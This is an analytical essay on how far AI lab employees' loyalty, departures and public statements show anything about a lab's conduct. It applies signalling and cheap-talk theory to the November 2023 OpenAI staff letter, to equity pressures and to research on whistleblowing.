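# What employees' loyalty reveals about an AI lab's conduct

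## When does staying at a lab, or defending it, tell an outsider anything?

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are the companies that build the most capable AI models. They do much of their work out of public view, so outsiders who want to know whether a lab behaves well often watch its employees. Many people count it against a lab when a researcher resigns with a warning, and in its favour when staff stay or defend it.

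A loyalty signal is an act by current staff that outsiders read as support for their lab. The most common is staying in the job and saying nothing. Staff can also sign a collective letter, as nearly all of OpenAI's employees did in November 2023 when they threatened to leave unless Sam Altman returned as chief executive. An employee can defend the lab by name, in an interview or on social media, or can turn down a better offer from a competitor. These acts differ greatly in how much the person sacrifices and how much thought goes into them.

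Outsiders want to learn about the lab's conduct, meaning its safety practices, its honesty, whether it keeps its commitments and how it treats staff who object. A lab that behaves well in one of these respects may not behave well in another. It could be open and generous with its own researchers while misleading regulators, and those researchers might sincerely praise it.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

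The usual terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Unhappy customers, members or employees can leave an organisation (exit) or stay and try to change it by complaining, arguing or organising (voice). Hirschman generally took exit to be easy, since a dissatisfied customer just buys elsewhere, and voice to be harder, because it takes time, effort and sometimes money. Loyalty, a member's attachment to the organisation, delays exit and so gives the member more reason to push for change from inside. A threat to leave is also more effective from someone who clearly does not want to go, provided that person really could.

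An employee can be loyal in Hirschman's sense and still disapprove of the lab. A researcher who thinks the lab is cutting corners on safety may stay because she cares about the place and believes she can improve it. To an outsider, she looks the same as a colleague who is content.

Exit and voice also combine in ways that make loyalty hard to judge. Saunders (2024) left OpenAI and then told a US Senate committee that he had lost faith in the company to make responsible decisions on its own about artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 two people still working at Anthropic publicly backed part of a departing colleague's accusations, although a count of who stayed would have classed them as loyal.

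### Costly signals and cheap talk

Hirschman's scheme describes the choices people have, but not what an outsider can infer from them. Economists have a separate theory for that.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) asks how an employer can identify able applicants without observing their ability. In its example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. Schooling doesn't raise anyone's output, but each unit of it costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would net 0.5 with the schooling and 1 without it, so he skips it. A more productive worker would net 1.25 with the schooling, so he gets it. The employer can then infer ability from the diploma. Any requirement between 1 and 2 has the same effect, but if it is below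 1, everyone gets the schooling and the diploma no longer distinguishes them.

The example depends on the signal being harder for one group to send than for the other. A costly signal is therefore an act so burdensome that people who do not hold the belief it expresses would rarely perform it. Spence counted time and psychic costs as well as money, and the psychic costs matter for labs. A researcher who distrusts her employer would presumably find it unpleasant to vouch for it in public, while one who trusts it would not mind. If both found it equally easy, an outsider would learn nothing from hearing either of them.

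Many shows of support require almost no sacrifice from the speaker. Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it does not directly affect anyone's payoff, and such talk is sometimes believable. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and a firm that could give her a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and the firm can take her word. If the demanding job pays better and the firm cannot easily monitor performance, she will claim high ability whatever the truth, and the firm should ignore her. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, states the general point that talk conveys nothing when the speaker always wants the same response. Farrell and Rabin suggest that a listener ask, "Why would she want me to think that?", which is a good question to ask about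 any employee's praise of a lab.

Most employees probably fall between the two Sallys. They would like outsiders to think a little better of the lab than it deserves, but would not want a dangerous lab to pass for a safe one. Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled this middle ground in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They found that the speaker's message reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that listeners learn more when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

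In a small version of the model, a lab's conduct falls on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand, and an employee wants outsiders to believe a figure 0.1 higher than the true one. The employee can credibly convey at most "bad" or "good", with the line between them at 0.3. Outsiders guess the middle of each band, which is 0.15 if they hear "bad" and 0.65 if they hear "good". The line falls at 0.3 because an employee of a lab at exactly that point wants outsiders to believe 0.4, which is halfway between the two guesses. "Bad" is therefore a serious warning, but "good" covers everything from rather poor to excellent. If the employee wants to raise the figure by 0.25 instead of 0.1, the lower band disappears, and outsiders learn nothing because the employee calls every lab good.

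Most people do have some reason not to lie, whether conscience or reputation. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* assumes that lying has a downside for the liar, but not one large enough to rule it out. This fits a false defence under one's own name, because colleagues who know better will read it and it will still be on record if damaging facts come out. Farrell and Rabin also concede that real people lie less than the theory predicts. A named defence is therefore some evidence, though much weaker than a real sacrifice.

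Employees who turn down a fortune to stay at a lab may be making a real sacrifice, but their chief executive's account of it is weak evidence. In 2025 Meta was trying to recruit from rival labs with signing bonuses of a reported $100 million. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million*, Burleigh (2025) quotes Amodei as saying that plenty of his staff had refused, some without even talking to Meta's chief executive, because they believed in the company's mission. Altman similarly said that none of OpenAI's "best people" had accepted, although at least seven of its staff had gone to Meta. Both men were describing their own labs, and each had reason to say this whether or not it was true.

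Even a refusal that outsiders can confirm is hard to interpret. Someone who picks Anthropic over Meta may only think Anthropic is the better of the two, and it could still behave badly. The employee may also expect to do better financially by staying. Refusals can also be short-lived, so they aren't reliable evidence of lasting confidence in a lab. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a package from Meta reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, joined Meta some months later, and resigned in September 2026, according to CTech's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit*. Meta had called the figure "ridiculous", according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*.

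### How far a signal should move belief

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a signal. It is the probability of an observation if the lab behaves well, divided by the probability of the same observation if the lab behaves badly. An outsider multiplies their initial odds that the lab behaves well by this ratio to get their new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose an outsider thinks a lab's conduct is equally likely to be good or bad, then learns that a randomly chosen employee has signed a letter supporting its leaders. If 95% of staff would sign at a lab with good conduct and 90% at one with bad conduct, the ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, and the outsider's belief in good conduct rises from 50% to 95/185, or about 51%. If signing takes more conviction, so that 60% would sign at a lab with good conduct and only 10% at one with bad conduct, the ratio is 6, and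 belief rises from 50% to 60/70, or about 86%.

These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show that a very high share of signatures can be weak evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on how many people would have signed at a lab that behaved badly, and outsiders never see that number.

In the first case, where 95% of employees would sign at a well-run lab and 90% at a badly run one, refusals are twice as common at the badly run lab. Learning of one refusal should cut belief in good conduct from 50% to about 33%. Signatures add up only if people decide separately. Ten independent signatures, each 1.06 times as likely at the well-run lab, would raise belief from 50% to about 63%. If nine of the ten signed because the first one had, belief should stay close to 51%.

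Leaving tells an outsider more than staying does, for much the same reason. An employee who leaves has to make a decision and usually has to give something up. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, before any of his equity (his ownership stake in the company) had become his to keep, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An employee can stay without deciding to, either because they never asked themselves whether to leave or because they asked and then got busy.

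Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that 1% of staff leave a well-run lab in a given month and 2% leave a badly run one. If an outsider starts out 50% confident that a lab is well run, seeing one employee leave lowers that to 33% (a likelihood ratio of 1/2). Seeing an employee stay for a month raises it to only 50.3% (a ratio of 99/98), and seeing them stay for a full year raises it to only about 53%. Turning down a job offer is stronger evidence than ordinary staying because the offer forces the employee to choose.

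Not every departure is an accusation. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, in the summer of 2026, saying that the role was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused position. Within days she was reported to be returning to OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). People often leave well-run companies for reasons like these, so the ratio for such a departure is close to 1. A departure deserves more weight when the person names the lab's conduct as the reason and loses something by leaving.

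### What staff are in a position to know

The best reason to listen to staff is that they see what outsiders cannot. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that current and former lab employees published in June 2024, makes this argument in support of critics. It says that labs hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how adequate their safeguards are and how serious the risks may be, and that employees are among the few people who can hold labs to account. If this inside knowledge is a reason to listen to critics, it ought to be a reason to listen to satisfied employees too.

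Many of these employees could also easily find other work. Top AI researchers have excellent outside options, meaning the best alternatives open to them if they left. Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's lead safety researchers, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month (Fortune, 2024). In July 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, left it for Anthropic. People with choices like these do not have to put up with conduct they find intolerable, so their staying should count for more than that of someone with nowhere else to go.

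That argument is sound, but it applies only to a small group. Axios describes a handful of elite researchers with extraordinary bargaining power, much more than a recruiter or an office manager at the same lab has. The researchers say they care about computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach, all of which a lab can offer while still behaving badly.

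Employees see only some of a lab's conduct. Nearly all of them can observe the daily culture, including whether colleagues are decent, whether managers listen, and what happens to a person who raises a problem. When hundreds of employees agree about that, outsiders have fairly good evidence of how the lab treats its staff. But very few employees are present when the board questions the chief executive or when senior leaders settle a disputed safety decision, and the rest learn about these events largely from the leaders themselves. Fortune reports that Amodei holds regular all-hands talks about his vision for Anthropic, and that as the company has grown he has concentrated on its mission and values and left more of the technical and product decisions to others. Even if the talks are entirely candid, staff who attend them hear about decisions secondhand. At OpenAI, a former board member, Helen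 Toner, made the disclosures in 2024 that raised public questions about the company's safety standards.

An employee who cannot see the relevant conduct is equally likely to sign a letter defending the lab whether that conduct is good or bad, so the signature has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and is no evidence either way, however sincere the signer. Suppose one employee in ten can see how the lab makes its safety decisions, and these insiders would sign 60% of the time if the lab is well run and 10% of the time if it is badly run. The other nine in ten know nothing about those decisions and would sign 90% of the time in either case. Overall, 87% of staff would sign at the well-run lab and 82% at the badly run one. If an outsider starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the lab is well run, a signature from an unidentified employee raises that to about 51%, while a signature from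 a known insider raises it to 86%.

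## What did OpenAI's staff sign in November 2023?

At Davos in January 2024, Altman described the staff letter as a mark of exceptional commitment. Pringle (2024), in *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’*, quotes him as saying that a mass resignation would have "torched everyone's equity", which for many employees was most of their wealth, and that it was "quite unusual" for people to do that. On this reading, the letter was a costly signal. But nobody had to resign because of it, and how much a signature proves depends on what the letter committed employees to do and what they knew when they signed.

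### The five days

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in 2023 the non-profit's board still governed the whole organisation, including its commercial arm. On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had removed Altman as chief executive because he "was not consistently candid in his communications". The announcement gave no examples. The four remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders who held no equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Greg Brockman, a co-founder, as chairman of the board, but expected him to stay on as the company's president.

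Brockman quit within hours, telling staff in a note quoted by Fortune (2023), "Based on today's news, I quit." SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that three senior researchers also left that day: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating risks from AI; and Szymon Sidor. All four resigned before Microsoft had publicly offered anyone a job, so their resignations are better evidence of personal trust in Altman than any later signature.

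Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, spent the weekend working with other investors to get Altman and Brockman rehired. On Sunday night Murati told a director that she planned to bring both men back. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Shear had long argued for a more cautious approach to AI and promised to hire an independent investigator to look into Altman's dismissal.

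Nadella announced soon after midnight in California that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join Microsoft. News of the staff letter broke about six and a half hours later, judging by the time stamps in The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge* (2023).

The directors did not give in at once. On Monday they were prepared to test whether employees would really leave, while some investors explored legal action against them, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, a Financial Times report carried in The Irish Times. Late on Tuesday 21 November, the company announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return (Fortune, 2023).

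OpenAI later published messages to staff from Altman and the new chair, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board, and D'Angelo stayed on it. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. The new board promised an independent review of what had happened. Pachocki, Madry and Sidor had come back, and Altman told staff that "we didn't lose a single employee".

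### Microsoft's offer

The staff could threaten to leave together because Microsoft had promised to hire them all. Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, explained that promise under oath in May 2026, in the trial of a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company of betraying its non-profit mission and Microsoft of helping it do so.

*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports Nadella's explanation that employees were planning to quit en masse and he did not want them to start a separate company or go to other recruiters. Internal documents revealed in court show that by 18 November, two days before the letter, he had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to employ them. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’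 in Musk-Altman feud*. He acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft but denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026).

Toner had testified the week before that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility" of the employees' threats and gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back. The offer to hire everyone also changed the board's view of how best to pursue the non-profit's mission. Both witnesses had a stake, since Microsoft was a defendant and Toner had voted to remove Altman, but their accounts are compatible. Nadella expected an exodus and prepared for it, which made it much easier for employees to leave.

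The offer gave the board more reason to fear the threat, because staff could now carry it out with little risk to themselves. For the same reason, the threat is weaker evidence to outsiders of the staff's conviction. Pringle reports that Microsoft offered to match employees' pay. An employee with a guaranteed job at the same pay does not need to believe in Altman as strongly to sign as one with nothing arranged.

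### How many people signed

Press counts of the signatures on Monday 20 November range from "nearly 500" to 747, mostly because people were still signing. The journalist Kara Swisher posted a figure of 505 that morning, which appears in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023) gave about 500, not counting Murati, Sutskever and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* has time-stamped updates through the day. The Financial Times put the total at 747 by the end of Monday, citing people with direct knowledge. On Tuesday, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still gave 725 or more.

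| When | Signatures | Share of 770 staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | 505 | 66% | Engadget |
| Monday, 11:45 a.m. | more than 650 | 84% | Maginative |
| Monday, 2:11 p.m. | more than 700 | 91% | Maginative |
| Monday, 6:58 p.m. | about 737 | 96% | Maginative |
| End of Monday | 747 | 97% | The Irish Times |

Reporters also disagreed about the size of the company. Swisher reported 505 signatures from a staff of 700, or 72%. Most later reports put the staff at about 770, which would make 505 signatures 66%. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* already used the larger figure when it reported "more than 500" signatures. Altman's recollection at Davos, "97%/98%", fits the final count, although 98% of 770 would be 755 signatures.

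Maginative does not give a time zone, but its times are probably Eastern, because Engadget had updated its story to report more than 700 signatures by 2:33 p.m. Eastern. If so, roughly 150 people signed in the two hours after the news broke, and about 50 more in the next two and a half hours. The first 500 or so had signed before the public knew about the letter.

By the end of the day, 23 people had not signed. That number doesn't show how many of them objected and how many were on leave or offline.

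### What the letter asked for

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* includes the full text of the letter. The letter opens with pride in the company, stating that its staff have built the best models, that millions of people use its products, and that it has never been in a stronger position. One sentence concerns safety: "Our work on AI safety and governance shapes global norms." This is a claim about influence, and a lab can shape other people's norms and still test its own models badly or break its promises.

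The signatories mainly criticised how the board acted. They wrote that the way it dismissed Altman and removed Brockman had jeopardised their work, and that the directors lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI. They complained that the board had given no written evidence for its allegations, had negotiated in bad faith and had replaced Murati within two days. They also objected that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

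The signatories complained that the directors had not supported their accusation against Altman, but they did not write that he had been candid with the board. An employee could honestly sign this while believing the accusation was false, believing it was true, or having no idea. The signatories also did not describe how OpenAI tested its models, whether it had kept its commitments or how it treated staff who objected.

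Much of the letter is also secondhand. The signatories wrote "we" about the products they had built and their surprise at the dismissal. But in describing the negotiations, they wrote that "the leadership team" had listened carefully to the board's concerns, tried to cooperate and come to realise that the directors were not up to their duties. Few of the 747 could have watched those talks. When they accused the board of bad faith, most were repeating what their executives had told them, so their signatures add little to the executives' own account.

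The signatories demanded that all current directors resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that Altman and Brockman return.

The staff settled for less than they had demanded. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat, and Hurd did not join the new board. Altman and Brockman pushed to keep their board seats and failed, according to Semafor. If Altman was right that no employee left, the staff did not treat a completely new board as a condition of staying. They may have cared most about Altman's return, or they may have been ready to accept any settlement that ended the crisis.

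### How binding the threat was

The wording of the threat is inconsistent. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, but in the same paragraph wrote that they "will take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands. The first phrase left each of them free to stay, though they used the second to warn the board not to count on that. The text set no date and did not oblige anyone to resign. Reuters reported simply that staff said they would resign.

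Threatening to leave also involved much less sacrifice than leaving. A signatory would have left only if the board held out and she then followed through. Suppose she thought there was a 20% chance that the board would hold out, and a 50% chance that she would leave if it did. Signing then meant a 10% chance of leaving for a job that Microsoft had already promised her. These figures are invented, but they show why Altman's argument about torched equity overstates what people gave up. They risked a loss, but didn't suffer it because the threat worked.

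People who signed late risked even less. Once 650 colleagues had signed, their departure would have wrecked OpenAI whether or not one more person joined them, so refusing to sign would not have protected the company or the refuser's stake in it. The first few hundred signatures are therefore stronger evidence than the last hundred of willingness to put something at risk.

### What ordinary staff knew

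Most employees had very little information that weekend. They had the board's public statement from Friday, with its unexplained phrase about candour, and a Saturday memo from Lightcap, which Fortune (2023) quoted in part. Lightcap wrote that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in communications between Altman and the board, and had nothing to do with malfeasance or with OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices. An employee who believed this would have concluded that the directors had thrown the company into chaos over a personal quarrel.

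Staff heard little of the directors' reasoning. In Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023), a person familiar with the board's thinking said that no single incident had led to the dismissal, but that the majority had come to doubt that Altman was being fully candid. These directors felt that they could not oversee the safe development of AI if they could not trust what he told them. Lightcap's memo could be accurate and still give staff the wrong impression, because there may have been no particular safety failure even though the board thought it was losing its ability to find out about one.

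The board relied in part on a written report by Sutskever that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to Piedmont Exedra's account of the 2026 trial. The staff's complaint that they had seen no written evidence was therefore a fair criticism of how the board communicated, but it did not show that no evidence existed. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors either, and an engineer at OpenAI was in a much weaker position to demand them.

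A week after Altman's return, a senior employee told Semafor that staff were happy to have him back but "still in the dark about a lot of things". They had heard repeatedly that the dispute was not about AI safety, but nobody had told them what it was about. Some had begun looking for jobs at rivals even after it was clear Altman would return, and the AI company Cohere had received several inquiries.

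That senior employee very probably signed too, since 97% of the staff did. If so, they signed for Altman and were glad of the result without knowing whether the board's accusation was true. Someone in that position would be about equally likely to sign whether or not Altman had been candid with the board, so their signature is almost no evidence either way.

A few of the 747 signatories knew far more than the rest. Murati and Lightcap belonged to the leadership team that dealt with the board, and Sutskever had voted for the dismissal before he signed. We can learn more from their signatures than from an ordinary engineer's.

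### Why people signed

The letter's most plainly stated reason is the unexplained dismissal, which every employee had experienced directly. The board had removed Altman as chief executive without warning, given one sentence of explanation and replaced his successor two days later. An employee could think this was a reckless way to run a company without admiring Altman.

Trust in Altman was another reason. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said at Davos that employees had pressed for his return because they believed it was the "right thing". She was an executive speaking alongside Altman, so her account of the staff's motives is weak evidence by itself. The Semafor interview supports it somewhat, because the employee who was pleased to have Altman back also admitted that things still felt "shaky".

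Many employees also feared that OpenAI would collapse. Some investors were considering writing their stakes down to zero, and competitors were openly recruiting its staff. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any researcher who resigned. On Monday Murati and several other employees posted the same sentence on X: "OpenAI is nothing without its people." The sentence expresses solidarity among colleagues and does not mention Altman.

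The letter leaves out two other motives for signing. Employees had been about to sell shares to investors in a deal that might fall through after Altman's departure, and some employees were reportedly pressured to sign.

We can't tell from the total how much each motive contributed. The total would be 747 if 300 people signed mainly out of trust in Altman, 250 because they feared a collapse and 197 because they were angry at the board. It would also be 747 if only 50 signed mainly out of trust in Altman and the other 697 signed for the other two reasons.

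### What a signature could support

The letter is good evidence that the board handled the dismissal badly, because it alleges this and staff could judge much of it for themselves. Many would presumably not have signed if the directors had given a full and convincing explanation. If 97% would sign after a botched dismissal and 40% after a well-explained one, an outsider who saw a 50% chance that the board had botched it would raise that to about 71% on learning that one randomly chosen employee had signed. The 97% and 40% are guesses, but a large gap between them is plausible. The directors could still have been right to remove Altman, even if they did it incompetently.

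The letter is weaker evidence that OpenAI ought to survive. The signatories clearly wanted their work to continue and were indignant that the board could contemplate the company's destruction, yet they were threatening to leave en masse and carry on at Microsoft. They seem to have cared more about keeping the team and its research together than about preserving an organisation under non-profit control. The board, by contrast, described its basic responsibility on the day of the dismissal as advancing OpenAI's mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. If the company had become an obstacle to that mission, closing it could in principle have been the right decision. Employees' attachment to their workplace is poor evidence of whether closing it would have been right, because they would feel attached either way.

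A signature is also limited evidence that Altman should lead the company. The signatories demanded his return, but they were comparing him with an outsider appointed on Sunday night by a board they had stopped trusting, while Microsoft was ready to hire their colleagues. An employee who would have preferred Murati, or a careful search for a new chief executive, had no way to say so in the letter. She could still sign for Altman because he was the only person likely to hold the company together that week. Her signature shows that she preferred his return to a probable collapse, but not whether she would have chosen him in calmer circumstances.

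The letter is weakest as evidence that OpenAI behaved well. Signatories did not have to vouch for the lab's honesty or its safety work, and most could not have checked what Altman told the board. The letter might have drawn almost as many signatures if OpenAI's conduct had been bad, because employees with serious doubts about its safety practices also had reasons to sign. A researcher who thought the company was releasing products too quickly might still have signed, preferring to argue for caution at OpenAI rather than see the same people build the same models at Microsoft.

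## How much does money weaken staff loyalty as evidence?

When the board dismissed Altman, many OpenAI employees were weeks away from selling equity worth millions of dollars, in a deal that would probably fail without him. An employee with that much at stake has a reason to support the company's leaders even if she distrusts them, so her signature on the letter calling for his return is weaker evidence of trust than one from a colleague with nothing to gain.

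### How OpenAI's equity worked

In 2023 OpenAI had an unusual "capped-profit" structure, which limited how much investors could earn. Employees received profit participation units instead of ordinary shares or stock options, as Fortune explained during the crisis. According to The Information, these units were essentially rights to OpenAI's future profits.

An employee's grant of units vested, or became hers to keep, over several years. In *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, Sohail puts the usual package at $2 million over four years, on top of a base salary that started at about $300,000. If a grant like that vested evenly, someone who left after one year would keep $500,000 worth of units and forfeit the other $1.5 million.

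Employees could not easily turn even vested units into cash. OpenAI had no plans to list on a stock exchange and was too expensive for anyone to buy outright, so employees relied on tender offers, which were organised sales of their units to investors. OpenAI had held three by June 2024, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars*. The first was in mid-2021, the second from April to June 2023 and the third from November 2023 to March 2024. An employee who missed one could wait a year or more for the next, with no guarantee of the price.

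### The sale that the dismissal interrupted

The third sale was in its final stages when the board acted. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading it, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, according to The Information. Employees were about to sell at around three times the valuation of that spring's sale, which was roughly $27 billion.

Over the next few days, the sale's prospects rose and fell with Altman's chances of returning. By Saturday 18 November, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information that they expected either no sale or a lower price. That night the sale looked safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. On Monday, after the board had appointed Shear, Fortune reported that the buyers had not yet wired the money, and called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Employees could see from press reports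 alone that their payout depended on him. The sale went ahead after he returned.

Much of the staff's equity was already in danger, and getting Altman back was the most obvious way to save it. This weakens Altman's argument that they showed their commitment by threatening to destroy that equity.

### What staff said about the money

Some employees admitted as much to Business Insider, which interviewed current and former staff after the crisis. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays some of their remarks, all anonymous. One person said that Altman "is not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". A former employee still in contact with staff said of the threat, "It was sort of a bluff that ultimately worked."

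The signatories seem to have been bluffing mainly about joining Microsoft. Staff saw the company as slow and bureaucratic, and DailyAI adds that they were prepared to leave OpenAI but hoped to join other AI startups. Microsoft's promise to match their pay was only verbal, according to Sohail, and one employee doubted that it would make up for the equity they would lose. Carrying out the threat could have been expensive, so signatories had a strong reason to hope that the board would give in first.

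A couple of anonymous remarks cannot show why 747 people signed. The former employee was describing other people's motives, and reporters looking for candid quotes tend to print the most cynical ones. Still, the remark about millions is fairly believable because it does not flatter the person who made it.

OpenAI's rapid hiring suggests that the Thrive sale doesn't fully explain why staff signed. The company had about 400 employees when The Information reported on the spring sale and about 770 in November, so at least 347 of the 747 signatories had joined in between. On an even four-year schedule, someone who had been there for six months would have vested only an eighth of their grant, and many companies let nothing vest in the first year. These newcomers had little or nothing to sell in December, yet nearly all of them signed. They did still have a financial interest in OpenAI's survival,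 since their unvested units would be worth little if it collapsed.

### What one signature was worth

Suppose an employee has $2 million of units to sell and thinks her signature raises the chance of the sale by 0.1 percentage points. Signing is then worth $2,000 to her on average. The 0.1 is a guess, but a reasonable one, because if 700 signatures together raised the chance by 70 points, each contributed 0.1 on average. $2,000 is not much to someone who earns $300,000 a year, but signing a letter takes only a minute.

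Money explains her signature only because signing cost her so little. Suppose instead that she meant to resign if the board held out, and thought there was a 10% chance it would. If leaving would have cost her $100,000 in forfeited units and disruption, the expected cost of signing was $10,000, five times the expected gain. A purely selfish employee would therefore sign only if she was bluffing. Altman's reading of the letter competes with the financial one, because the sale can explain why so many people signed only if signing was nearly free, and in that case signing doesn't show much commitment.

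Money weakens a signature as evidence because it leads people to sign regardless of what they think of the lab. The table compares an employee with a large financial stake to one with none. The signing rates are invented, and the outsider starts out 50% confident that the lab behaves well.

| Employee | Would sign if the lab behaves well | Would sign if it behaves badly | Outsider's confidence after a signature | Outsider's confidence after a refusal |
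|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large stake | 98% | 95% | 51% | 29% |
| No stake | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |

An employee's financial stake in the lab makes her support almost worthless as evidence, but her refusal to support it is still informative, because she has passed up a chance to protect her own wealth. The same goes for public criticism by someone with equity to lose, and for a resignation like Jacob Coxon's, which meant giving up unvested equity.

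### Equity and the freedom to criticise

OpenAI also used equity to discourage criticism directly. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that the company could take back vested equity from departing employees who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would forbid them to criticise the company. CNBC reports that the agreement had no end date.

The terms had been standard since 2019, according to Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024). Some people had seven days to sign. At least two who asked for more time met resistance, and OpenAI told one of them that not signing "could impact your equity". Altman wrote that he had not known about this and should have. Vox then published documents from April 2023 with his signature. They set up the holding company for employees' equity and gave it almost unlimited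 power to take units back or block their sale.

Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that OpenAI apologised, removed the clauses from its exit papers and began releasing former employees from them. OpenAI also said it had never taken away anyone's vested equity. That may well be true, but the threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out. Someone with $2 million of vested units who saw a 5% chance of losing them by refusing to sign would face an expected loss of $100,000. Gizmodo reports that most departing employees signed.

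These terms make the silence of people who left before May 2024 poor evidence that they had no complaints. They explain less about the staff letter, because the terms applied to departing employees and some current staff had never heard of them. One employee who resigned in June 2024 wrote on the company's internal chat of being "shocked and angered" when the news broke.

Current and former employees were also increasingly worried about their access to tender offers, and the reports about vested equity added to that worry. CNBC quotes exit papers in which OpenAI told leavers that they could not take part in future sales unless they signed a general release of legal claims. Sellers also had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". One former employee asked OpenAI in writing whether it would ever exclude people from a sale, and had no reply when CNBC published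 its report. When access depends on the company's judgement, a cautious person may say nothing because they cannot know which remarks are safe.

The rules for selling also favoured people who stayed. In at least two tender offers, current employees could sell up to $10 million of units, while former employees could sell only $2 million, usually some months later. Someone with $10 million vested could sell everything in one round by staying but would need five rounds after leaving. OpenAI told staff it would try to hold about one round a year, so leaving could mean waiting four more years to sell everything.

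OpenAI replied that it had offered all eligible current and former employees the same price, regardless of where they worked or what they had signed. It said it handled former staff separately to avoid delaying sales for current ones. That is a plausible business reason, but an employee deciding whether to leave still has to consider the delay, and may stay for the money when she would otherwise have left.

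### Stock options and whistleblowing

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) looks for a link between equity and silence at ordinary public companies. It examines whether firms that shareholders had sued for misstating their accounts gave rank-and-file employees more stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Misreporting usually inflates the share price, which makes the options more valuable, so employees who hold them benefit until someone speaks up.

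The sample covered 784 lawsuits from 1996 to 2011 against 663 firms, with 1,243 firm-years of alleged violations, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016). The comparison group was all other firms in ExecuComp, an executive pay database, that faced no such allegation.

According to Posner (2016), the accused firms granted ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49% of their outstanding shares while the misreporting lasted, compared with 1.62% at the other firms. The accused firms' grants had averaged 2.17% before the misreporting began, and fell to 1.67% after it became public.

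The comparison among the accused firms is more relevant to staff loyalty. Option grants during the violation averaged 1.37% of shares at firms where an employee blew the whistle and 2.44%, or 78% more, at firms where nobody did. Employees' total option holdings showed a similar gap, averaging 3.47% of shares at firms with a whistleblower and 6.14% at the others.

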